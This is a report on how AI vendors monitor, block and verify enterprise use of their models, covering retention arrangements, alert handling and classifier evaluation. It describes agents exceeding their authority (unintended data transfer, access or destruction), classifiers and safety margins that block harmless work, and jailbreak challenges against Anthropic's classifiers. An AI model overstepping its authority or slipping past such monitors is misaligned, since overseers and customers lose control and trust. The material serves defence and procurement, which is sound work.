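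These review samples are separate from the data that other Azure functions store. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, files for fine-tuning and batch processing stay in the customer's own Azure environment, where the customer can delete them at any time and can usually add its own encryption key. That key doesn't give the customer control over text that Microsoft has set aside for abuse review. Microsoft's monitoring doesn't cover every model sold on Azure, since Anthropic processes the data for Claude on Microsoft Foundry.

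Unlike EFS and PSP, Google's and Microsoft's 2025 terms do not give customers custody of the records used for misuse detection. Both companies may well have changed these terms since then, particularly for their newest models, so customers should check the current version.

### The arrangements compared

The EFS rows are for a customer that has turned on its own storage, its own key and fully automated review. Legal exceptions, including the one for suspected child sexual abuse images, apply throughout.

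| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who holds the keys | Who runs detection | What the vendor learns | Who may read the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI, or the customer if it sets up its own key | OpenAI | Text and classifier results | OpenAI's authorised staff |
| OpenAI, Modified Abuse Monitoring | OpenAI, only for functions that need it | OpenAI, or the customer | OpenAI, on each request | Classifier results | No OpenAI staff for abuse review |
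| OpenAI, ZDR | Nobody, for eligible functions | No stored text to encrypt | OpenAI, on each request | Classifier results | No OpenAI staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Customer, 30 days, selected exchanges only | OpenAI alone, or jointly with the customer | OpenAI, across requests | Alert category and severity | Customer, if it can decrypt the records |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI, selected exchanges only | Customer should confirm | OpenAI, across requests | Alert category and severity | No OpenAI staff |
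| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text only | Customer should confirm | OpenAI | Flagged text | OpenAI's reviewers |
| OpenAI, Private Inference (alpha) | Depends on the retention arrangement | Protected hardware, while the model runs | OpenAI's software | Category and severity, if used with PSP | Nobody while the model runs, if the hardware is secure |
| Google, Gemini API (2025 terms) | Google, 55 days | Google | Google | Text and classifier results | Google's authorised staff |
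| Google, Vertex AI (2025 terms) | Google, up to 30 days, suspicious use only, many customers exempt | Google | Google | Logged prompts | Google's authorised staff |
| Microsoft, OpenAI models on Azure (2025 terms) | Microsoft, samples from suspicious accounts | Microsoft | Microsoft | OpenAI gets no prompts or responses | Microsoft's authorised staff |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring (2025 terms) | Nobody, for abuse review | No stored text to encrypt | Microsoft | OpenAI gets no prompts or responses | Nobody |
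| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Anthropic or the cloud provider, or an eligible customer | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Flagged text, if Anthropic holds it | Approved reviewers, for flagged text |
| Anthropic, ZDR | Nobody, apart from flagged text | No routine log to encrypt | Anthropic or the cloud provider, on each request | Classifier results | Customer should confirm for flagged text |
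| Anthropic, EFS bought directly | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Probably the account and type of harm | Customer's staff |
| Anthropic, EFS on Amazon Bedrock | Customer | Customer | Amazon | No prompts or responses | Customer's staff |

### Which arrangement suits which customer

A large bank should usually choose ZDR with PSP under its own key, or EFS with all three options on, because it already has staff to manage keys and to investigate alerts at night. The choice between them may depend on the bank's cloud provider. Both services can store records on Amazon S3, but only PSP works with Azure storage and only EFS with Google's. If the bank already logs its employees' prompts, PSP has the advantage of adding only a small second store. If it doesn't, EFS gives its investigators a fuller record.

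A bank that uses both vendors must run both services, each with its own storage and alerts. Neither vendor can see what the other has detected, so only the bank can connect a thief's requests to Claude with the same thief's requests to GPT.

For a hospital with its own security team, ZDR with PSP currently looks better than EFS, because EFS is in beta and Anthropic's agreement for patient data generally excludes beta functions. The hospital should get written confirmation that OpenAI's healthcare addendum covers the PSP records and the detection software. A smaller hospital might prefer Private Retention with PSP, because it would have no bucket to secure, OpenAI's staff could not normally read the records, and the addendum allows patient data under this arrangement. The hospital would have to ask for Private Retention, though, because OpenAI presents it as something OpenAI imposes.

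A small firm without a security team should generally avoid holding the records itself. Gogia told CBINEWS that zero retention only moves the burden of investigation. A ten-person accountancy has no staff to take on that work or to read a serious alert overnight. It could also leave its storage open to the internet by mistake, which is probably a greater danger to its clients than a vendor's reviewer reading one flagged conversation.

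If the firm's contracts allow outside review, a vendor's ordinary 30-day monitoring is probably the safest choice. If they don't, the firm can apply for ordinary ZDR and use a model that doesn't require stored records, which will be good enough for most letters and spreadsheets. It could also buy a product from a specialist supplier that already has a retention agreement with the vendor and employs people to handle alerts. The firm then needs written terms from every company in the chain, as Convective advises, because a supplier's promise to delete a tax return doesn't bind the vendor whose model processed it.

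## Blocking dangerous requests and admitting verified users

Vendors block some requests as they arrive instead of only looking for misuse afterwards. The blocks also stop legitimate work, such as a bank's tests of its own defences. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let customers apply for fewer blocks by showing who they are and what they are working on.

### How vendors restrict use

A vendor can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Because the model itself refuses, this safeguard works the same way whatever the customer's retention arrangement. Jailbreaks can still get past this training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used jailbreaks to get help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

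Classifiers can catch some dangerous requests that the model would answer despite its training. If a classifier scores a request as too dangerous, the vendor can withhold the answer or cut it off partway.

Anthropic often has a weaker model answer a blocked request instead of refusing it. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades* that Claude Fable 5.2 passes blocked biology and cybersecurity requests to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The user sees a notice when this happens. A hospital that has tested Fable on a task may therefore get some answers from a model it hasn't tested, so its software should record which model wrote each answer.

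Rate limits cap how many requests or tokens an account can use in a given time. They slow down an attacker who rewords one prompt hundreds of times. But vendors use them largely to share out computing capacity, and a limit high enough for a large bank also lets someone who steals the bank's API key send many harmful requests.

Account suspension is the least targeted method, since one employee's misuse could cut off a whole organisation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends attaching a safety identifier to each request, such as a scrambled version of the user's email address. OpenAI can then trace misuse to one user without learning their name, and is less likely to disrupt everyone else. A milder option than suspension, for accounts OpenAI considers risky, is to have Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests.

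All five methods still work under ZDR because none of them needs stored text. Suspension becomes less reliable, however, because the vendor may have only its classifiers' results as evidence, and a wrongly suspended customer will have no conversation to show in its defence unless it kept its own logs.

### What Fable blocks

Like the earlier pairs, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with different safeguards. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

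When Fable 5 returned to the market in July, after US export controls had interrupted its release, Anthropic published four categories of cyber request:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging medical devices. Fable's classifiers try to block all of these.
- High-risk dual uses, which both attackers and defenders need, such as breaking into a system to test it. Fable blocks these too.
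- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning systems that are open to the public. Fable allows many of these but blocks a large fraction.
- Benign uses, such as fixing known flaws or analysing security logs. Fable should allow these.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some harmless requests to make sure it catches the dangerous ones that resemble them. It calls this a safety margin and made it wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

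The rules have since loosened. Fable 5.1 could look for software vulnerabilities, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that safeguards still redirected requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and for exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

Safeguards were even stricter for biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at launch Fable 5 passed nearly every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic's tests had found that Fable 5 could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift". Since August, it has answered far more everyday medical questions, but life sciences research questions still go to Opus.

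### What this costs regulated work

Constantin lists toxicology and virology among the subjects that remained blocked in August. Drug companies need both, because they have to study a new drug's toxicity before giving it to people, and developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Captopril, a common blood-pressure drug, came from toxins in snake venom. A chemist looking for a similar drug would probably get many answers from Opus instead of the model the company is paying for, though those answers may be good enough.

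Anthropic's July list of high-risk uses included security assessments of the systems banks use for payments, interbank messaging, and clearing and settlement. But the EU's DORA rules require financial firms selected by supervisors to undergo simulated attacks on their live systems, generally at least every three years. A bank could still use human testers or a weaker model for these tests, but criminals may use a stronger model.

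Anthropic's own benchmark results roughly indicate how much the safeguards reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, and Opus 5 scored 52.3%. The safeguards may therefore have removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5, though some of the five-point difference between Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 could be due to chance. A company that never asks about security or biology would lose much less performance.

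Astra's safeguards can interrupt work unrelated to either subject. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its authority, and warns that this monitoring may stop harmless tasks, especially long ones. In ChatGPT or Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the user may be able to review the action and continue, but through the API the task stops. An insurer that uses an agent to process claims overnight therefore needs a way to detect a stopped task before morning.

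### How often the blocks are wrong

Anthropic has published several figures for Fable, but they measure different things.

| Date (2026) | Model | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions |
| August | Fable 5 | About 85% fewer biology requests go to a weaker model |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than on Fable 5 |
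| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% less likely than Fable 5.1 to block a safe prompt |

Only the June figure, from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), measures how often the safeguards trigger rather than how much they have improved. It includes both correct and mistaken blocks. The September improvement came partly from Anthropic's decision to allow vulnerability searches, so it doesn't show that the classifiers became 60% more accurate.

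An older result comes closer to being a true error rate. In early 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that a set of classifiers aimed mainly at chemical weapons raised refusals on a sample of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is very low, but Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to block much more. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra makes fewer unnecessary refusals than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no rate.

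Even an accurate average would be of little use to a drug company. If 20 of its 1,000 employees work on toxicology and Fable blocks everything they ask, the company's overall rate could still be only 2%. A customer should collect a few hundred real prompts from the team most likely to have trouble and count how many Fable redirects. If it redirects none of 300 representative prompts, the true rate for that team is probably below 1%.

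### Getting verified by Anthropic

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels of access. All include Mythos 5.2 as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
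| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose a bank wants Red Team Access for the employees who attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

1. The bank's account owner or administrator submits one application for the organisation, with its legal name, address and registration number. The applicant needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
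2. The bank describes the team and confirms that somebody with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. It must also provide evidence of its security programme, such as a current ISO 27001 certificate, and of the team's skill, such as professional certifications or a redacted test report.
3. The bank attests that it has certain protections, including background checks, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing.
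4. Anthropic reviews the application. If the bank already qualifies for Defense Access, it gets that while it waits. If Anthropic turns it down, it can reapply after seven days.
5. An administrator turns on access in a separate workspace and adds members of the named team. Administrators count towards the limit of 75, and exceeding it cuts off every workspace until the bank is back within it.

The team can then ask Mythos to write an exploit for a flaw in the bank's own website. The team still can't use Mythos for extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and Anthropic warns that some permitted requests will fail. Tests of interbank transfer systems may require Specialized Access, for which Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. A European bank might reasonably hesitate to describe its weakest systems in its application.

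Cyber verification doesn't change the biology safeguards, so a drug company has to apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program instead. In September Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. It had expanded both programmes by November, but a company outside the US should confirm that it is eligible before planning work around Mythos.

Verified users also accept more monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in the cyber programme without an exemption. In April, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* said organisations with ZDR couldn't join. By July, they could join by setting up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Now a customer with an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can keep ZDR for internal work. Anthropic says eligible customers will be able to hold the records themselves once EFS is generally available, so a bank in the beta should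 ask whether it already qualifies.

The conditions for joining the programme also depend on the cloud provider. On the version of Claude that Google manages, a verified customer has to turn on data sharing with Anthropic, which may defeat the bank's reason for choosing that version. On Amazon Bedrock, only customers with a retention exemption can join for now, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the programme normally requires.

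Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It can also remove users who use their access to serve clients without separate approval. If a bank hires outside testers, the testing firm therefore has to join the programme and then get approval for client work.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and the release of Astra

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue suits most defenders and covers work such as finding vulnerabilities, analysing malware and checking that patches work. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, and allows approved users to test exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) says Blue gives access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, which suggests the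 model's trained refusals remain.

Individual applicants must be at least 18 and set up extra account security. OpenAI then considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Organisations control access separately for each API project, so a bank can give its security team access without unlocking the same capabilities in a customer-service chatbot.

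Daybreak became more important with Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. It released Astra to a limited set of Daybreak organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were due to get access within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

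Most of those customers got a restricted version. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the standard release refused even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw is real. OpenAI gave the advanced capabilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later. It acknowledged that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted.

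### The case for verification

Anthropic argues that whether a high-risk request is legitimate work or an attack depends on who is doing it and under what authority. Even a better classifier can't determine this from the prompt. That is why, in the earlier made-up example with ten security testers for every attacker, the probability that a request came from an attacker could never exceed 1 in 11.

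Suppose that nine of the ten testers pass verification and that an attacker has a 5% chance of passing. Then about 1 in 180 verified accounts belongs to an attacker, compared with nearly half of the unverified accounts that send such requests. The vendor can leave the verified accounts mostly alone and treat the others with much more suspicion. Real checks may well be less accurate than this, but even much less accurate checks would be useful.

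Other industries already verify customers and then keep monitoring them. A bank has to identify a new customer, understand what the account is for and watch for transactions that don't fit. In the US, a pharmacy must register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) before it can buy opioids, and its distributor must report orders of unusual size, frequency or pattern. Registration alone didn't prevent the opioid crisis. In 2017 the distributor McKesson agreed to pay $150 million over allegations that it had failed to report suspicious orders from pharmacies. This supports Anthropic's decision to keep monitoring customers after verifying them.

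Vendors compare less favorably with the DEA in how they handle refusals. The DEA normally has to offer a hearing before it revokes a pharmacy's registration, and all distributors rely on the same register. Anthropic and OpenAI each set their own standards, and an attacker rejected by one can try the other.

### Objections and replies

Verification favours large firms because a big bank already has an ISO certificate and a red team, while a county hospital may have one overworked security engineer. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, from the research firm Forrester, made a similar complaint about Mythos's cost and approval process, and said the divide between haves and have-nots in cybersecurity had "just widened".

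Anthropic has partly addressed this. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and a small testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes Claude Security, which lets customers benefit from Mythos without access to the model. It scans their code with Mythos and returns only a list of flaws and suggested fixes. The hospital's engineer can't ask it for an exploit, so Anthropic doesn't need to vet the engineer as closely. This works well for organisations that write their own software, but less well for a hospital whose main weakness is an old scanner bought from another company.

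The objection that vendors become gatekeepers is harder to answer. Anthropic sells Claude Security and also decides which other security companies may build products on Mythos. It publishes its criteria, which helps, but a rejected applicant can only reapply to Anthropic. Forrester calls the safeguards a control that customers depend on but don't operate.

Governments could decide who gets access instead, with proper appeals, but they can also cut everyone off at once. Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 security leaders asked the US government in June to reverse its ban on Fable 5, arguing that it disarmed defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap. An independent appeals body would be a sensible compromise, and vendors could set one up without waiting for a law.

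Finally, a verified account is more valuable to steal. Anthropic's security rules are a serious attempt to deal with this. Defense Access already requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened the three-week campaign that criminals ran on one victim's key, unless they could also steal each new key. From 15 December, Defense Access will ban long-lived keys and require programs to prove their identity to get credentials that expire quickly.

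These rules do little against a malicious insider who has passed the background check. Monitoring is also harder on these accounts because a red team's ordinary work looks like an attack. Unlike the vendor, the bank knows which systems its team has permission to attack and when. If Mythos is writing exploits for any other system, the bank can tell that something is wrong even if every prompt looks routine.

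## Handling an alert

When the detection software finds a suspicious pattern under EFS or PSP, the customer's staff have to investigate, because the vendor's staff normally can't read the conversation. A bank therefore needs people who can open the records, trace the requests to a person or program and stop them, sometimes at night.

### What each vendor sends

Pogorelec reports that Anthropic's alert record, the Safety Case, can go straight into a customer's SIEM (security information and event management) system. A SIEM collects warnings from all of an organisation's computers, so an analyst might see that a key named in a Safety Case belongs to an engineer who opened a phishing email an hour earlier. Because the Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, a bank can show it to analysts who aren't cleared to read the conversation.

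OpenAI sends the customer the full PSP alert but itself receives only the alert's category and severity. Its August preview doesn't list what a full alert contains, but OpenAI has published the format of a related alert, for agents that may have exceeded their instructions. *Misalignment monitoring* explains that software reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop the conversation. The customer's system first receives a message containing only an ID, which it uses to fetch the alert.

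OpenAI's *Get project safety alert* lists four categories for these alerts: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and "other". The alert also identifies the model, the request and the response. For zero-data-retention (ZDR) requests, OpenAI leaves the reason blank. A hospital using ZDR might therefore learn that an agent may have sent data somewhere it shouldn't have, but the hospital would have to find out for itself which data and where.

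Some customers won't get these agent alerts. OpenAI monitors requests made through its newer Responses API, though it can automatically stop a conversation only if it can follow the context from one call to the next. It doesn't apply this monitoring to its older Chat Completions API, so an insurer that built its claims agent on that API would receive no agent alerts and might wrongly assume that nothing was wrong.

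### From the alert to the correction

Suppose a bank that buys Claude directly and uses EFS gets a Safety Case at 2 a.m. The case concerns an API key that the bank issued to a program for testing payments software. The bank would follow much the same steps for an alert from OpenAI.

1. Receive the alert. The bank's SIEM should phone whoever is on call, since an email could sit unread until morning. That person checks that the alert is genuine, because an attacker might send a fake one to trick the bank into shutting down its own systems. OpenAI signs its agent alerts for this reason. OpenAI also requires customers to set up alerts separately for each API project and for ChatGPT and Codex workspaces, so a bank that sets them up for one project won't receive them for the others.

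2. Find the matching records. The analyst copies the relevant exchanges to a place where automatic deletion won't remove them, then reads them. For an OpenAI agent alert, the analyst looks up the request and response IDs in the bank's own application logs, which works only if the developers recorded those IDs. Anthropic also offers a Compliance API, which supplies activity data to security teams, but it can't replace the stored records here. Anthropic doesn't provide prompts or responses through it for customers that build their own software on the Claude Platform.

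3. Identify the user or agent. The key identifies only a program, so the analyst checks which server or employee was using it and from what network address. The Compliance API is more useful at this step. According to Anthropic's *Claude now works with more security and compliance tools*, it covers logins, administrators' actions and changes to settings. An administrator's login from an unfamiliar address just before the first odd request would suggest theft. If the requests came from an agent, the analyst needs to know who started it and what they told it to do.

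4. Contain it. If requests are still arriving, the bank should do this before it finishes identifying the sender. Revoking the key stops the thief, but also stops the payments tests, which is a good reason to give each program its own key. An agent may also hold passwords for other systems or have started a program that runs without the model, so the bank has to deal with those too. OpenAI warns that an agent may have completed an action before the monitoring notices, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Even if an OpenAI alert lists a request as paused, this confirms only that OpenAI registered a block.

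5. Decide whether misuse occurred. OpenAI tells customers that a flag doesn't establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. In this case, the prompts ask how to get into another bank's payment system, nobody had approved a test, and the engineer responsible for the key was asleep. The analyst concludes that somebody stole it. If the engineer had been running an approved test, the analyst could close the alert with a short note, preferably after a colleague had checked it.

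6. Report it. The bank's lawyers work out whether any legal deadline has started, and the bank warns the other bank. It should also tell the vendor, even about a false alarm. A vendor that knows only the category and severity can't tell an approved test from an attack.

7. Correct the cause. The bank finds that a developer had left the key in a shared file, so it replaces the key with credentials that expire quickly. It then searches the rest of its stored records for anything else the thief did. If an agent had caused the alert, the bank might take away its power to delete data or make it ask a person first.

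### How many alerts to expect

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Consider a hypothetical bank with 200,000 sessions a month, 4 of which involve misuse. Its detector catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sessions. In an average month it finds 3.6 real cases and raises 200 false alarms, so about 2% of its alerts are real. At 20 minutes each, the alerts take 68 hours to review.

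The table compares this detector with two that raise a tenth as many false alarms.

| Detector | Real cases found | False alarms | Total alerts | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 3.6 | 200 | 204 | 2% | 68 hours |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 3.6 | 20 | 24 | 15% | 8 hours |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 2.4 | 20 | 22 | 11% | 7 hours |

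Lowering the false-alarm rate tenfold saves the bank about 60 hours a month. Catching every real case instead of 90% of them would barely change the workload. But a vendor can always reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, which can also cause the detector to miss more real cases. The detector in the last row of the table misses 1.6 real cases a month, compared with 0.4 for the second one, yet it looks almost as good to an analyst working through the queue.

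Sixty-eight hours is less than half of one person's working month, but the alerts can arrive at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, even before allowing for holidays and sickness. A large bank already has people on duty for other security warnings, and they can probably handle another seven alerts a day, but a county hospital may have nobody on duty at night.

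Handling times also vary widely around the 20-minute average. An analyst might dismiss an approved test in two minutes, while a real break-in could occupy a whole team for weeks.

False alarms can also make analysts careless. With the first detector, an analyst sees about 56 false alarms for every real case and may well start closing alerts too quickly. If analysts wrongly dismiss one in five of the real cases the detector flags, the share of misuse the bank catches falls from 90% to 72%.

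### When the vendor acts by itself

The safety checks for dangerous biology and chemistry requests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 suggest how it might enforce its rules against a PSP customer. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The period is for stopping the requests, so a drug company that answered the email promptly but let them continue could still be cut off.

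OpenAI may also act against a single user. It can delay the user's answers while it runs more checks. If it is confident that the user broke its policies, it blocks the safety identifier that the customer attached to that user's requests. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier.

This is harsh on a chemist whom OpenAI blocks by mistake. The drug company could assign the chemist a new identifier, but it should get OpenAI's agreement first, because OpenAI tells customers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. The company should also send OpenAI's warnings to the team that handles alerts, because a developer who receives one may not realise that a week's notice has started.

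In its September announcement of EFS, Anthropic said that flags go to the customer and "their people take it from there". It gave no deadline for a response and didn't explain what happens if nobody responds, though the setup instructions it sends to eligible customers may cover both.

Anthropic may itself act on an alert. It keeps classifier results even under zero data retention (ZDR) so that it can enforce its usage policy. Its 2025 commercial terms allowed it to suspend a customer that it reasonably believed was breaking its rules, and required it only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice.

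Cloud providers can act too. AWS has long warned Bedrock customers that it may ask them about suspected misuse and suspend their access if they don't respond. Microsoft's 2025 rules for OpenAI's models on Azure normally gave customers a chance to explain or fix the problem first, unless the abuse was severe or repeated.

A vendor needs some power to act without waiting for the customer, because the customer may be the wrongdoer, or may be unreachable while a thief uses its API key to attack a hospital. But a vendor that can't read the conversation will sometimes be wrong, so it should start with the smallest restriction that would work, such as suspending one key. A bank should try to get this requirement into its contract, along with a response time and a phone number that someone answers at night.

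### Appealing against a restriction

A PSP customer can investigate OpenAI's decision using its own records. If it wants to appeal or show that the work was legitimate, it can choose what to share with OpenAI, but it may have to give up some of the privacy it adopted PSP to protect. For example, a law firm might be able to clear itself only by showing OpenAI a privileged memo.

The firm should first offer evidence that reveals less than the prompts. A partner could confirm in writing that the firm is defending a client accused of hacking, which would explain why a lawyer asked how the attack worked. A bank could send the approval for a security test, with its dates and the names of the target systems. OpenAI may still insist on seeing the prompts. It doesn't say in its preview how long an appeal takes or whether the restriction stays in place meanwhile.

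Letting the customer select the evidence also creates a problem for OpenAI, because a dishonest customer could leave out or edit the worst exchange. OpenAI could detect edits by keeping a numerical fingerprint of each stored record and checking it against what the customer submits. It would also know if a record was missing, though not what the record contained.

Anthropic has an online form for appeals against account suspensions. A large organisation would probably contact its account manager as well. EFS customers can draw on a full set of exchanges, but PSP stores only selected ones, so a hospital using PSP may need its own logs to show that a worrying question came in the middle of an ordinary research project.

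### How the process fails

The simplest failure is that nobody reads the alerts. A customer has to fetch Safety Cases from its storage or through an API, so if it never connects them to its SIEM, they may pile up unread. The same can happen when the only employee who understood the alerts leaves. A customer can check for this by sending itself a fake alert every month, without warning the team, and timing how long a person takes to respond.

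An administrator who misuses the model may also be in charge of the logs. They could delete records and mark the alert as a false alarm, and under EFS the vendor has no copy to disprove it. The bank should send a copy of every alert to a second team that the administrator doesn't control, such as internal audit. Audit can then ask why an alert has no matching records. It shouldn't rely on the vendor to supply the missing records, since OpenAI warns that its agent alerts don't provide a complete audit history.

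Records can also expire before anyone reads them. Suppose an attack begins on 1 March, the software recognises the pattern on 28 March, and the bank deletes each record after 30 days. The bank then has about three days before it starts to lose the earliest exchanges, which may be the ones that reveal how the thief got in. If the alert arrives on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Tuesday, some of those exchanges will be gone. The bank could avoid this by automatically copying an account's records when an alert arrives. It could also keep all records for longer, but then it would have more sensitive text to protect.

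The hardest failure to fix occurs when a thief splits the work across several customers' stolen keys. For example, a bank might see odd questions about a target while a hospital sees odd code, and each may reasonably close its alert. The vendor is the only party that deals with both, but under PSP it knows only that two customers had alerts of certain categories at about the same time.

A vendor could still tell both customers that another organisation had received a similar alert, without naming it, and suggest that they look again. Banks can also share information through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, the industry's channel for warnings about attacks, and hospitals have a similar body. These channels work better for technical details, such as a thief's network address, than for prompts that contain client information. Somebody must also first recognise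 that the alert is worth sharing.

### Who should investigate

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told CBINEWS in August that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the case to the customer. EFS then moved Anthropic much closer to OpenAI's position. Gogia's complaint that zero retention only shifts the work of investigation now applies to both companies. Help Net Security similarly told security chiefs at regulated firms that they were now responsible for the alert queue.

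Large customers would say they asked for this, because often only their own trained and cleared staff may read the material. FIS, which supplies technology to banks, said one benefit of EFS is that flags go directly to FIS's own security team. Another customer welcomed control over what happens after an alert.

Customers have the better argument about most individual alerts, since a bank's analyst can find out in one phone call whether the bank approved a test. But the vendor's reviewers see attacks on many customers and would recognise a new technique sooner. The customer's analyst lacks that experience unless the vendor shares what it has learned in the alert, for example by explaining which steps of a known attack the requests resemble. Vendors could do this without reading anyone's text.

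The argument is also weaker for organisations that had no part in designing these services. A small hospital may have nobody who is both cleared to read patient records and able to recognise an attack. It could hire a security company to investigate, under an agreement that meets HIPAA's requirements. The company would still read some patients' records, but the hospital would choose the company and set the rules. A law firm could do the same, and would have a stronger claim to privilege than if a vendor's reviewer had read the file, because the investigator would be working for the firm. Both would have to pay the security company, whereas Anthropic's reviewers did this work at no extra charge under the June rule.

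## Checking whether the safeguards work

When Anthropic and OpenAI announced EFS and PSP, neither said how much misuse its service catches. Much better public evidence exists about the classifiers that check each request as it arrives, particularly for chemical and biological weapons. To find out whether the new services would detect an attack spread over several weeks, a customer has to test them or find someone who can.

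### What a buyer or supervisor needs to know

A customer needs to know what share of misuse the system catches and what share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags. The vendor should report both at the same alert threshold. The share of misuse caught is much harder to measure, because the total has to include misuse that nobody noticed.

The customer also needs to know how quickly the system raises an alert. A bank should ask what share of test attacks the system flagged before the attacker finished, because an average alert time can be misleading. The usual measure of resistance to determined attackers is how many hours a skilled person needs to get past the safeguards reliably. To check that the vendor's staff can't read content, the customer needs evidence about who has permission, what software runs and which exceptions apply, since no single number can prove it.

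| What a buyer needs | Anthropic's announcement of EFS | OpenAI's announcement of PSP |
|---|---|---|
| Share of misuse caught | No figure | No figure |
| False-alarm rate | No figure | No figure |
| Time to detection | No figure | No figure |
| Resistance to determined attackers | No test of EFS | No test of PSP |
| Proof that staff cannot read content | A promise, with optional customer-managed keys | A promise, with optional customer-managed keys |

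OpenAI's PSP white paper and the setup instructions Anthropic sends to eligible customers give more technical detail, so a buyer should read those first and then ask, under a confidentiality agreement, for whatever is missing. EFS only entered beta in late November, so Anthropic has had little time to measure it on live attacks, but it could have tested it on past ones.

OpenAI argues in its guidance on outside evaluations that the most useful reports specify what claim a test was designed to check. The claim that PSP "detects misuse across requests" is too vague to test. A testable claim might be that PSP flags 80% of attacks split over two weeks on one account before the attacker finishes, with at most one false alarm per 1,000 sessions.

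### How the first classifiers performed

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections it introduced in May 2025 for models that might help someone who has basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. These protections relied on constitutional classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block.

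Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack an early version of its classifiers. In an estimated 3,000 hours, none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that gets detailed answers to most questions on a forbidden subject. Anthropic then held a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

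Successful jailbreaks also produced less detailed answers than an unguarded model. Across the eight questions, their average scores add up to about 69% of the unguarded model's total. The jailbreaks scored slightly higher on one question (4.8 points against 4.4), although Anthropic says the unguarded model scored "consistently much higher". The gap in total scores probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak degrades the answers, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

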